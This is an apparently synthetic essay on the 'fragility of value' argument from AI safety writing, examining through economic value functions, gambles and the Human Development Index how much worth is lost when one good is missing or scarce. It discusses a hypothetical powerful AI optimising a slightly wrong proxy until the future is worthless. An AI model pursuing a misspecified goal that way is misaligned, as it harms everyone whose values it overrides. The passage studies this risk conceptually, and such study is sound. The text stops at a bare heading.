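# Diminishing Returns and Complementarity Among Goods: What Each Implies for the Fragility of Value

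## The claim that losing one value loses nearly everything

Fragility of value is the claim that an agent who optimises strongly for slightly wrong values will produce an outcome that has little value by the right ones. The claim developed among writers on artificial intelligence, who ask what a very powerful machine would do with a future under its control. But it concerns the more general question of how the worth of a whole depends on the separate things that make it good.

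Two ideas from economics bear on this claim. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before, as the fifth slice of toast at breakfast adds less than the fourth. Complementarity means that more of one good raises the value of a further unit of another, as owning a bicycle frame raises the value of a pair of wheels. People easily confuse the two because both imply that a world with a great deal of one good and none of another loses value. But the size of that loss can differ greatly depending on which idea applies.

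### Yudkowsky's three omissions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the best-known version of the argument in a 2009 blog post, *Value is Fragile*. He held that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. By metamorals he means roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.

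Yudkowsky does not object to a galaxy of creatures quite unlike us who find value in goals of their own, which is his response to the obvious objection that the claim is parochial. If things go right, he expects strange beings with pleasures he could never understand. He fears a dull universe, and his stock example is one tiled with paperclips by a machine that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips.

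He supports the claim with three thought experiments, each of which removes one thing from a mind that has nearly all of human value.

In the first case, the mind lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. In the second, the mind knows which feelings people most enjoy but does not care whether those feelings correspond to anything outside itself. It feels that it has made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In the third, the mind values everything people value except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether this last case is possible.

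He concludes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would leave the future worthless, though he does not think every dimension is like this. A dimension here is one distinct thing that makes outcomes better. He describes the three futures, expects the reader to recoil from them, and refers to years of earlier writing for the rest of the argument, so the post itself does not derive the conclusion.

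Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would not stop endlessly replaying one experience, because the judgement "this is pointless" comes from a value that the mind lacks. Humans hold the standard by which the repetition looks like a mistake. If no future mind holds that standard, none will want to restore it, so the error is permanent as well as large.

In 2013 Yudkowsky added a comparison with telephone numbers, which the wiki entry *Complexity of value* also uses. Someone who dials nine of a friend's ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90% similar to the friend. The comparison goes further than the thought experiments. Every digit of a telephone number matters, whereas Yudkowsky allows in his post that the future could survive the loss of some values. A digit that is off by one is also as useless as a digit that is off by five, so the comparison equates a small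 error about a value with the total loss of that value. The thought experiments don't support this, because each of them removes a value entirely.

### How different is "slightly different"?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, addresses this gap in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of holes in the argument that AI threatens human survival. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value does not survive having a component set to zero. This is an odd meaning for "fragile", and it implies little about smaller errors. One could equally call human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but systems that learn from many photographs hardly ever do, and Grace observes that almost none of the portraits on a website of machine-generated faces look blatantly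 wrong. Forgetting boredom is likewise the kind of mistake a person would make when trying to write down human values from memory, which Grace guesses was closer to the plan in 2009 than it is now.

Grace also asks what a small but catastrophic error would look like. If an AI valued satisfaction slightly more than it should, relative to joy, it is hard to see why the resulting world would be a moral disaster.

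The point about faces is good evidence about which errors a learning system tends to make, but weaker evidence about how much harm an error does once an agent optimises hard. A face generator is asked to produce typical faces. Maximising a value function is more like searching all possible images for the one that scores highest on some learned measure of "face".

A value function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. A proxy is a function that an agent maximises in place of the true one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the best general argument he knows for expecting trouble from proxies. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) agrees with Grace that the three omissions are rather specific ways of being slightly different, but he notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim too. For instance, Yudkowsky claims that if one had an exact 1,000-byte specification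 of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly.

The argument is called "extremal Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Among familiar outcomes, a proxy for value is correlated with the true value function. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space of outcomes, where that correlation breaks down. The highest possible proxy score is then no evidence about an outcome's true value, so the outcome's expected true value is that of a random arrangement of matter, which is about zero.

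The argument depends on the correlation breaking down, and Carlsmith says more is needed on when and why it does. A wide search does not necessarily break it. If the true function adds up ten goods and the proxy adds up the same ten with slightly different weights, whether the two still agree tolerably well at the extremes depends on the resources each good takes to produce and how fast its returns fall, so the shapes of both functions need to be examined.

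Carlsmith generalises the argument from machines to any two agents. If A and B have slightly different values, then a future that A optimises very intensely will, by default, be quite low in value according to B. The claim therefore applies between people too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with repeated bliss, or with the mere feeling of a good life, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future about as thoroughly as a paperclip machine. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, get on well enough in ordinary life with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But under extreme optimisation, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

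Carlsmith does not accept that most people, given such power, would create futures as worthless to one another as a future of paperclips. He thinks a great many would do far better. Grace is reassured by the variety of human values. Since they already cover a region rather than a single point, Grace argues, an AI whose values fell inside that region would produce a future no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by other people. Whether this should reassure you depends on how good you would find a stranger's ideal future, which is the point in dispute.

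### Measuring value by gambles

The argument needs a cardinal scale, on which the size of a difference in value has meaning, because "low in value" means little without one. A ranking of futures from worst to best is not enough, since it leaves open whether the second-best future is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than nothing.

Gambles provide it. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard a near-ideal future is to reach, give extinction the value 0 and a best feasible future the value 1. By "best feasible" they mean what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is then worth half the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of the best or extinction. More generally, if a future F is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the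 best and 1 − p of extinction, then

V(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

This works for any moral view whose comparisons between prospects meet four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard:

- For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- If Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
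- Mixing the same third prospect, at the same odds, into both sides of a comparison does not change the verdict.

On some moral views, certain outcomes cannot be compared, so these views fail the first condition and cannot be placed on the scale. For the other views, only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Equal steps on the scale have equal value, so moving the future from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as moving it from 0.45 to 0.55.

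The scale can give surprising results because it measures what a person would risk, not how warmly they describe a future. Someone who calls a future wonderful but would trade it for a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction values it below 0.6. Most people would probably refuse to trade a guaranteed paradise on those terms. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that, for this reason, their view that most good futures fall far short of the best is not intuitively obvious.

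"No Easy Eutopia" describes a future it calls common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live at any time, wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they please. There is no war, and very little suffering even among animals. In a table of illustrative figures, this world has a value of 0.8 under moral views that put a ceiling on total value, but only 0.0001 under a view without a ceiling, because the best feasible future is so much larger. Someone who held the view without a ceiling would give up common-sense utopia for a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise.

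Yet the people in common-sense utopia are just as happy on either view. "Almost worthless" can therefore mean that a future is hardly better than an empty universe, or that it achieves a tiny share of what was possible but is still wonderful in absolute terms. A value of 0.0001 is compatible with both meanings, since 0.0001 of something vast may itself be vast. Telling them apart requires a familiar comparison, such as whether the step from extinction to this future is bigger or smaller than the step from extinction to one good century on Earth.

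Yudkowsky means the absolute kind. He writes of a future "whose loss you wouldn't mourn", and nobody could say that of common-sense utopia. It is less clear whether his own examples are that bad. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines (devices that give people the feeling of a life without its reality), but he still thinks a universe of them would be worth giving up a lot for if the alternative were paperclips. If he is right, the second omission might lose nearly all of the value that was possible and still leave a good deal.

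### Three ways to get a value wrong

Every version of the argument involves an evaluator, who judges the outcome by their own values, and a maximiser, whose values shape it. When a head teacher draws up a school timetable that parents have to live with, the head is the maximiser and the parents are the evaluators. The head can go wrong about physical exercise in three ways.

- **Omission:** exercise is not among the head's aims at all, and the timetable has none.
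- **Shortfall:** exercise is on the timetable, for five minutes a week.
- **Misweighting:** the head does care about exercise, but treats an hour of maths as worth three hours of it, where the parents would have said two.

Omission and misweighting are errors in the maximiser's goals, while a shortfall is a deficiency in what the evaluator gets. A misweighting may cause a shortfall, or it may only shift the timetable by ten minutes without noticeable loss. Yudkowsky's three futures are all omissions, while Grace's example of slightly favouring satisfaction over joy is a misweighting. Much of their disagreement comes from reasoning about different errors under the same name.

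The blog post *On the fragility of values* argues that the fragility lies in specifying values, and that the right values are reasonably robust once fully specified. If the maximiser is then given an extra aim, the world will still be good, provided that pursuing that aim sacrifices little by the standards of the original values. A commenter objects that even an omission need not be fatal, since the modern world produces plenty of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximise it. Similarly, children at a school with no exercise on the timetable may still run about at break. How much of an omitted good survives depends on whether the maximiser's other aims happen to produce it, which is less likely if the maximiser controls every detail.

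Diminishing returns could make a slightly wrong future either safer or worse. Many people hope they make it safer. An agent that gains less and less from each further unit has less reason to seize everything for the sake of a little more, and an evaluator who already has plenty of most goods loses little without the last units. Carlsmith touches on this hope when he asks whether designers could give an AI values that level off, if such values would help with extremal Goodhart. But diminishing returns also count against a world where one good gets all the resources. The last of those resources add almost nothing there, and they would have added the most if used for the missing good.

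## Diminishing returns and complementarity defined and told apart

Diminishing returns and complementarity both describe how the value of one more unit of a good changes. With diminishing returns, the change comes from having more of the same good, while with complementarity it comes from having more of a different good.

Let V be the value of x units of one good together with y units of another. In calculus, the derivative ∂V/∂x is the value of a little more x with y fixed. If the first good has diminishing returns, this derivative falls as x rises, so the second derivative is negative:

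∂²V/∂x² < 0.

If the two goods are complements, ∂V/∂x rises as y rises, so the cross-derivative is positive:

∂²V/∂x∂y > 0.

If the cross-derivative is negative, another unit of x adds less when there is more of y, and the goods are substitutes. For smooth functions the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so if butter is a complement to bread, bread is a complement to butter. These examples were already standard when friends of the American economist John Bates Clark compiled *Economic essays* in his honour. One contributor observes that the desire for one more loaf depends on the quantities of butter, a "completing" article, and cake, a "competing" one.

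Many goods come whole or not at all, and differences then do the work of derivatives. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Factored Utility*, considers a program that books travel. A flight and a hotel room for the same day are complements because

V(flight, room) − V(no flight, room) > V(flight, no room) − V(no flight, no room).

A flight and a room are complements because the flight adds a lot for a traveller who has a room and little or nothing for one who doesn't. Two outings on the same day are substitutes if the traveller has the energy to enjoy only one. But if both are in the same distant valley, they may be complements, because the long drive is worthwhile only if the traveller does both. So whether two goods are complements can depend on the circumstances as well as the goods.

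### Five functions of two goods

Neither property implies the other. The table shows how much value an extra unit of x adds under five simple value functions. With diminishing returns, this amount falls from the first column of numbers to the second, where only the amount of x has changed. With complementarity, it rises from the first column to the third, where only the amount of y has changed.

| V | Second unit of x, with 1 of y | Third unit of x, with 1 of y | Second unit of x, with 4 of y | Properties |
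|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| √x + √y | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.41 | diminishing returns only |
| xy | 1 | 1 | 4 | complements only |
| √(xy) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.83 | diminishing returns, complements |
| √(x + y) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.21 | diminishing returns, substitutes |

If value is √x + √y, each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before, and the amount of y has no effect on how much x adds. If value is xy, each extra unit of x adds the same amount, but that amount depends on y. With four units of y, for example, the first unit of x and the hundredth both add 4.

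The last two functions both have diminishing returns, but their cross-derivatives have opposite signs. In √(x + y), only the total matters, as with two brands of flour. An extra unit of y lowers the marginal value of x by as much as an extra unit of x would, so the cross-derivative equals the second derivative, and both are negative. Goods are therefore substitutes when diminishing returns apply to their total, and independent when diminishing returns apply to each good separately, as in √x + √y.

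Returns also depend on whether one good grows or both do. If x and y both double, xy becomes four times as large and √(xy) twice as large, while √x + √y grows by only about 41%. So √(xy) has diminishing returns in each good alone but not when both grow in proportion, because the extra y exactly offsets the falling returns to x.

### Essential goods

A good is essential if the outcome has no value without it, however much there is of everything else. Both goods are essential in xy, because the product is zero if either good is zero. Saying that each good is worthless without the other is a much stronger claim than saying that they are complements.

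Suppose x units of one good and y units of another are together worth x + y + xy. Another unit of x adds 1 + y, which rises with y but doesn't depend on x, so the goods are complements at every level without diminishing returns. Each good still has value without the other. Ten units of x with no y are worth 10, while ten units of each are worth 120. Similarly, a pianist and a violinist might each give a good recital alone, but give a duet that is better than the two recitals put together.

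The implication does hold in the other direction, at least for a step up from nothing. If both goods are essential, then x adds nothing when y is absent and something when y is present, which is the flight-and-room inequality. But essential goods can still be substitutes once there is plenty of both. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, discusses a person who faces surgery and cares about money to spend and about health, where zero health is instant painless death. One of the functions he considers has, in its simplest version, the form

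V = 1 − e^(−xy).

V is zero if either good is zero. When both goods are scarce, they are complements. Raising x from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.086 to V if y is 1 and 0.148 if y is 2. But V cannot exceed 1, so when it is already close to 1, more of either good adds little. Raising x from 1 to 2 adds 0.23 if y is 1 and only 0.02 if y is 4. Similarly, money is useless to the dead, but a healthy person may gain less from extra money than a moderately ill one. A good is essential if V is zero without it, and this does not settle the sign of the cross-derivative, which can vary from point to point.

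Min-like aggregation is an even stricter kind of dependence, in which the scarcer good alone determines the value. With V = min(x, y), as with left and right shoes, a tenth left shoe is worth nothing to someone with nine right ones. An abundance of one good can never make up for a shortage of the other, whereas with V = xy it can, as long as the shortage is not total.

### Two gambles

People can say which of two gambles they would choose, even though they can't directly observe the derivatives of their own values. Because gambles fix the cardinal scale, diminishing returns and complementarity each correspond to a choice between gambles.

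A test for diminishing returns holds the second good fixed and offers a choice between five units of the first for certain and an even chance of one unit or nine. Both options average five units. If each further unit adds less value than the last, the four units between five and nine add less than the four between one and five, so the gamble could lose more value than it could gain. If x units are worth √x, for example, the sure amount is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 2 on average. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, compares two alternatives that differ only in whether half the fish in a stream die for certain or there is an even chance that all or none die. Keeney thinks most people would prefer the certain loss of half, though he offers this as a plausible guess rather than a survey result.

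To test for complementarity, let each good be either high or low and offer two gambles. The first is an even chance of both goods high or both low. The second is an even chance of the first good high and the second low, or the reverse. Someone for whom the goods are complements prefers the first gamble, because

V(high, high) + V(low, low) > V(high, low) + V(low, high)

is the flight-and-room inequality with its terms rearranged.

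The test is useful because the effect of diminishing returns within each good cancels out. Each good has an even chance of being high in both gambles, so a person's caution about either good alone affects both gambles equally. If high is nine units and low is one, then under √x + √y, where returns to each good fall steeply, both gambles are worth 4. Under √(xy), the all-or-nothing gamble is worth 5 and the mixed one 3. Under √(x + y), the all-or-nothing gamble is worth 2.83 and the mixed one 3.16.

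Peter and Rey (2022), in *The many faces of multivariate risk-taking*, call the preference for the mixed gamble correlation aversion and link it to the sign of the cross-derivative. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, had already identified it as a type of risk aversion that arises only when there is more than one good, and showed that additive functions lack it, however sharply the returns to each good diminish. Eeckhoudt, Pagani and Peluso point out that economists use the same sign to sort goods into complements and substitutes when no risk is involved.

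Much of this literature looks at people who want to hedge, so that at least one thing is sure to go well. For example, *Multiattribute Utility Satisfying a Preference for Combining Good with Bad* works out which utility functions suit someone who would rather pair good lotteries with bad ones than good with good and bad with bad. Anyone who holds that happiness and knowledge are complements has to reject hedging for those two goods, and prefer a coin toss between a world with plenty of both and a world with hardly any of either. Whether people actually have such preferences is an empirical question.

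### A scale from substitutes to essential goods

The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed a two-good function that puts diminishing returns and complementarity in separate places. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, sets it out for engineers:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂.

Here u₁ depends only on the first good and u₂ only on the second. Each runs from 0, when its good is at the lowest level considered, to 1, when its good is at the highest. Overall value u also runs from 0, when both goods are at their lowest levels, to 1, when both are at their highest. The number k₁ is the overall value when the first good is at its highest level and the second is at its lowest, and k₂ is the overall value when those levels are swapped. If the lowest level is zero, k₁ and k₂ are what each good is worth alone.

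The form follows from an assumption called utility independence, made for each good in turn: preferences among gambles on one good do not depend on the amount of the other. Fix the second good at some level. Gambles determine a scale except for its zero and its unit, so value must now have the form a + bu₁, where a and b may vary with the second good. The number a is the value with the first good at its lowest level, which is k₂u₂. The number b is what a full supply of the first good adds. That is k₁ when the second good is at its lowest and 1 − k₂ when the second good is full, and the same assumption about the second good means that b moves between these two figures in proportion to u₂. So b = k₁ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₂, which gives

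u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Comparing the two versions shows that K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂). The weight on the last term is the value left after adding up the worth of each good alone. The shapes of u₁ and u₂ determine whether each good has diminishing returns, and the sign of K determines whether the goods are complements. u₁ can have any curvature without changing K.

If both goods have the same worth alone, k, then a single number describes how they interact.

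| Worth of one good alone, k | Weight on the combination, 1 − 2k | K | Relation between the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.82 | substitutes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | independent (additive) |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.25 | complements |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 80 | strong complements |
| 0 | 1 | undefined | both essential |

At k = 0.7, the two goods taken separately are worth 1.4 in total but only 1 together, so they partly substitute for each other. At 0.5, their separate values add up to exactly the value of having both. At 0.4, a fifth of the value of having both comes from the combination, and at 0.1, four fifths does. At 0, the first two terms vanish and u = u₁u₂. This last case lies outside Keeney and Raiffa's form, which requires each good to be worth something alone, but it is the form's limit as k approaches 0.

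To apply the test for complementarity, let high mean a full supply and low mean none. The gamble on both goods or neither is always worth 0.5, and the gamble on one good or the other is worth k, so the goods are complements whenever k is below 0.5. The value of k also determines how much risk a person would accept. Someone with k = 0.1 would give up a guaranteed full supply of one good for any chance above 10% of having both, with neither as the alternative. Someone with k = 0.4 would need a chance above 40%. Both can truthfully say that the goods are complements, but only the first person's preferences come close to supporting the claim that losing one value means losing nearly everything.

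The number k depends on the range of amounts considered as well as on the goods. Take x + y + xy again. If a full supply is one unit of each good, both together are worth 3 and one alone is worth 1, so k is a third. If a full supply is ten units of each, both together are worth 120 and one alone is worth 10, so k is a twelfth. The value function is the same in both cases, and ten units of one good alone are worth more than one unit, but they are a smaller share of the value of the best outcome.

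Some value functions do not fit the form. Under √(x + y), someone with none of the second good would accept 4 units of the first for certain in place of an even chance of 0 or 16. With 9 units of the second good, the same person would need at least 7. Preferences among gambles on one good thus depend on the amount of the other, which utility independence rules out.

For three or more goods, under somewhat stronger assumptions, Keeney and Raiffa's approach gives a similar form with a single K for all of them. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* shows that the assumptions can be checked by asking only about trade-offs between two goods at a time or gambles on one good. Because K has only one sign, either every pair of goods must be complements or every pair must be substitutes. The same function cannot treat bread and butter as complements and bread and cake as substitutes. Keeney suggests that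 the form may still be a good approximation where its assumptions do not hold exactly, or that different versions may work for different ranges.

The vocabulary of this field can also mislead. Keeney's term for any function with K different from zero is "multiplicative", because in that case

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂).

That covers both the substitutes at k = 0.7 and the complements at k = 0.1. Aggregation is multiplicative in the stricter sense only at k = 0, where overall value is the product of the goods, so a zero in one makes the whole zero.

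### The logarithm problem

All this seems to draw a firm line between the two ideas, but a fact from school algebra threatens to erase it:

log(xy) = log x + log y.

The product xy has complementarity but no diminishing returns, while the sum log x + log y has diminishing returns but no complementarity. Yet the two functions rank all outcomes in the same order as long as both amounts are positive, because the sum is the logarithm of the product and a larger number has a larger logarithm. For example, both rank five units of each good first (with a product of 25), two of one and twelve of the other second (24), and one and twenty third (20).

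The function −1/(xy) also gives this order, and its cross-derivative is negative. So the same ranking of outcomes is compatible with the goods being complements, independent or substitutes. Two people with these value functions would rank any list of certain outcomes the same way.

Taking logarithms to turn a product into a sum can work even when the amount of a good is zero, even though log 0 is undefined. The function x + y + xy equals (1 + x)(1 + y) − 1, so it ranks outcomes the same way as log(1 + x) + log(1 + y). Under both functions, three units of one good alone tie with one unit of each. The same method works for Keeney and Raiffa's form whenever K is not zero, because 1 + Ku is a product. Choices among riskless outcomes therefore cannot determine K.

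The chain rule shows why. If f is any increasing function, then f(V) ranks outcomes as V does, but its cross-derivative is

f′(V) · ∂²V/∂x∂y + f″(V) · ∂V/∂x · ∂V/∂y.

The second term depends on how f curves. If more of each good is better, a sharp enough upward curve makes the whole expression positive at a given point, and a sharp enough downward curve makes it negative.

The functions xy, log x + log y and −1/(xy) rank certain outcomes identically but rank gambles differently. The all-or-nothing gamble gives an even chance of both goods high or both low, and the mixed gamble gives one high and the other low. If high is ten units and low is one, then under xy the all-or-nothing gamble is worth 50.5 and the mixed one 10, so the all-or-nothing gamble is better. Under log x + log y, with logarithms to base 10, each is worth 1, so neither is better. Under −1/(xy), the all-or-nothing gamble is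 worth −0.505 and the mixed one −0.1, so the mixed one is better. Abbas explains that any increasing transformation of a function works equally well for choices without uncertainty, but choices under uncertainty need the particular function whose average value ranks the gambles.

He also gives an example to show that writing a value function as a product is no evidence that the goods in it are complements. Someone who receives money this year and next, and who has a standard kind of caution about the total, has the value function −e^(−γ(x + βy)), where γ measures the caution and β discounts next year's money. This equals −e^(−γx) · e^(−γβy), a product of one term for each year. But the cross-derivative is negative, so payments in the two years are substitutes, as one would expect of money.

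Essentiality, unlike complementarity, can be identified from the ranking of outcomes alone. If y is essential, all outcomes without y tie, because no amount of x makes any of them better. Increasing transformations preserve ties, so none can turn xy into a function like √x + √y, under which an outcome without y still improves as x grows. The sum log x + log y is not an exception, because it falls without limit as y approaches zero, and no value on the scale fixed by gambles can be infinitely low. One could therefore test whether knowledge is essential by asking whether more happiness would still be better than less in a world without knowledge. Anyone who answers yes does not think knowledge is essential, though they may still think it is a strong complement.

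### How economists changed the definition

Economists ran into the same difficulty in the 1930s. *Complementarity and Demand Theory* (Lenfant 2006) describes complementarity as one of the most debated concepts of the period. Paul Samuelson looked back on the dispute in a 1974 essay, and Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya base much of the short history in *On Behavioral Complementarity and Its Implications* on that essay.

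Under the older definition, which Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto based on introspection, goods are complements if having more of one raises the marginal value of the other, meaning that the cross-derivative of utility is positive. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934), John Hicks and Roy Allen wanted a theory of demand built only on how people rank what they can buy. They saw that the cross-derivative could not be part of such a theory because it changes with the scale chosen for utility. Chambers and Echenique later proved that if a finite record of a shopper's purchases is consistent with any rational preferences, it cannot rule out that the goods are complements in Edgeworth and Pareto's sense.

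The newer definition uses prices. Suppose butter becomes more expensive, and the shopper receives just enough extra income to be as well off as before. If they now buy less bread, bread is a complement to butter. This definition requires only that the shopper can rank combinations of goods. It works for any number of goods and gives the same answer whichever good's price changes. But when there are only two goods, it always classes them as substitutes, even if people value them mostly together, because a shopper who buys less of one must buy more of the other to stay equally well off.

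Introductory textbooks leave out the compensation and define two goods as complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. A shopper who maximises xy spends half their income on each good at any prices, so cheaper butter has no effect on how much bread they buy. The function xy is the simplest example of complementarity on the older definition, yet its two goods are substitutes on the compensated test and unrelated on the textbook one. Chambers and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one of the price-based definitions and recommend choosing according to the problem.

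Samuelson proposed keeping the cross-derivative and stating which scale it refers to, and he suggested two scales. One is a money metric, which measures an outcome by the income a person would need, at fixed prices, to be equally well off. Schlee and Khan (2020), who defend a version of this measure in *Money-Metrics in Applied Welfare Analysis*, write that it gradually fell out of use after critics argued that it led to inegalitarian recommendations. A plainer drawback is that it is hard to use for judging whole futures, because nobody sells novelty or knowledge by the unit at a fixed price. The other scale is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which uses gambles.

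The fragility claim needs a scale that measures differences in goodness, but setting that scale by people's choices among gambles makes their caution part of their values, which some people will resist. Someone might believe that xy is the true measure of how good a life is, and also be so cautious that they judge gambles by log(xy). Their choices would then show diminishing returns and no complementarity, although they would say that each good makes the other better. If they want to keep their caution separate from their values, they need another way to measure differences in goodness, and they must then explain what "nearly worthless" means on that measure.

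## How much is lost when one good is missing or scarce

How much value disappears along with one good depends on how the goods combine. Economists often describe this with the constant-elasticity function, in which a single number controls how well one good can stand in for another. Let xᵢ be the supply of good i, from 0 for none to 1 for a full supply, and let aᵢ be its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

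V = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

On the scale that gambles fix, V is 1 when every good is in full supply and 0 when there is nothing at all.

Here ρ (rho) is at most 1. At ρ = 1, V is the weighted average of the supplies, so aggregation is additive. As ρ approaches 0, V approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the supplies together. With ten equally important goods, this is the tenth root of the product of their supplies. As ρ falls toward negative infinity, V approaches the supply of the scarcest good, which is min-like aggregation.

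The function is named for how someone with a fixed budget would respond to a change in relative prices. If one good becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, they reduce the ratio of the first good to the second by about 1/(1 − ρ) per cent, however much of each they started with. That is 2% at ρ = 0.5 and 1% at ρ = 0. In the limit where only the scarcest good counts, they don't change the ratio at all.

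Whenever ρ is below 1, each good has diminishing returns and every pair of goods is complementary, so we cannot tell from the function alone which property causes a loss. We can separate the two effects by comparing the function with the sum a₁x₁^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ, which leaves off the outer exponent, 1/ρ. For ρ between 0 and 1, this sum has diminishing returns without complementarity, and it ranks outcomes in the same order as the original function.

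### One good in ten removed

Suppose there are ten goods, each with a weight of 0.1. Nine are in full supply and the tenth is missing. The nine terms add up to 0.9, so the constant-elasticity function gives V = 0.9^(1/ρ).

| ρ | Value left, constant-elasticity function | Value left, plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 66% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 90% |
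| 0 or below | 0% | no finite figure |

Under the plain sum, the loss is 10% however steeply returns diminish, as long as the other goods stay as they were. The curve determines how much of a good's value comes from its first units and how much from later ones, but omitting the good loses the value of every unit. The extra loss in the middle column comes from complementarity.

Losing one of ten goods destroys nearly all the value only if complementarity is very strong. For that loss to remove nine tenths of the value, ρ must be below about 0.046. At ρ = 0.5 the goods are still complements, but a world that lost three of the ten would keep 49% of its value.

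The loss also depends on the number of goods. At ρ = 0.5, losing one of two equal goods leaves 25% of the value, while losing one of a hundred leaves 98%. Someone who thinks of value as a few broad goods will therefore find it more fragile than someone who thinks of it as many narrow ones, even if they agree about ρ.

This function also makes either every good essential or none, whereas Yudkowsky thinks only some are. A mixed function can represent his view. If value is the supply of one essential good multiplied by the average of the other nine, losing the essential good leaves nothing, and losing one of the others leaves 89% of the value. So we can't infer much about the other goods from evidence that one is essential.

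### One good in short supply

The results are different when a good is scarce. In the next table, nine goods are again in full supply, but the tenth may be scarce instead of missing. The table also includes the plain product, x₁x₂…x₁₀, for comparison. The product is not a constant-elasticity function as defined above, because doubling every good would multiply it by 1,024 instead of 2.

| Value function | Tenth good at half | At 10% | At 1% | Missing |
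|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (ρ = 1) | 95% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 94% | 87% | 83% | 81% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 94% | 81% | 69% | 35% |
| Geometric mean (ρ → 0) | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0% |
| ρ = −1 | 91% | 53% | 9% | 0% |
| Minimum (ρ → −∞) | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain product | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

When the tenth good is at half supply, the first five functions give almost the same value. They diverge only as the good becomes very scarce. Even at 1% supply, the geometric mean is close to the function with ρ = 0.1, although the tenth good is essential only under the geometric mean. Under the geometric mean, the tenth good would have to fall to about a thousandth of its full supply before half the value was lost, and to a ten-billionth before nine tenths was lost.

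When a good is scarce, the geometric mean falls less than the plain product because its exponents give each good steep diminishing returns. With ten equal goods, the geometric mean is x₁^0.1 × x₂^0.1 × … × x₁₀^0.1. Half the full supply of a good gives 93% of its factor, and a hundredth gives 63%. In the plain product, half the supply gives half the factor. But zero raised to the power 0.1 is still zero, so diminishing returns reduce the loss when an essential good is scarce but not when it is missing entirely.

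The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has used both kinds of average for its Human Development Index, which combines scores for health, education and income. It switched from the ordinary average to the geometric mean in 2010. A worked example in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) gives Benin 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.515 and the ordinary average is 0.525, so the switch makes little difference for a country with no extreme weakness.

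The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean makes a great difference when one score is near zero. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) considers a country with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. The arithmetic mean is 0.3 and the geometric mean is 0. If the first score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0. Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero in 2010, when its income per head was $176 and the Human Development Index counted $163 as zero. Anand reports Martin Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe could have left last place through better health alone only if its life expectancy had reached 154 years.

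Such results depend heavily on where zero is set. A floor of $100 would have made Zimbabwe's income score about seven times as large and its overall score nearly twice as large, whereas the ordinary average would have risen by only about 0.02. UNDP has evidence for some of its floors. It sets zero health at a life expectancy of 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one. It is much less clear what amount of a good like novelty or autonomy counts as none, and anyone who calls such a good essential needs to specify that amount.

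Anand also has a moral objection to the geometric mean. Its cross-derivatives are positive, so an extra year of life adds more to the index in a rich, educated country than in a poor one. He thinks an extra year should count equally everywhere, and recommends returning to the ordinary average. His objection is persuasive for income, which matters mainly for what people can do with it, but less so for happiness, since few people would insist that an extra year adds as much to a miserable life as to a happy one.

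### Worthless or infinitely bad

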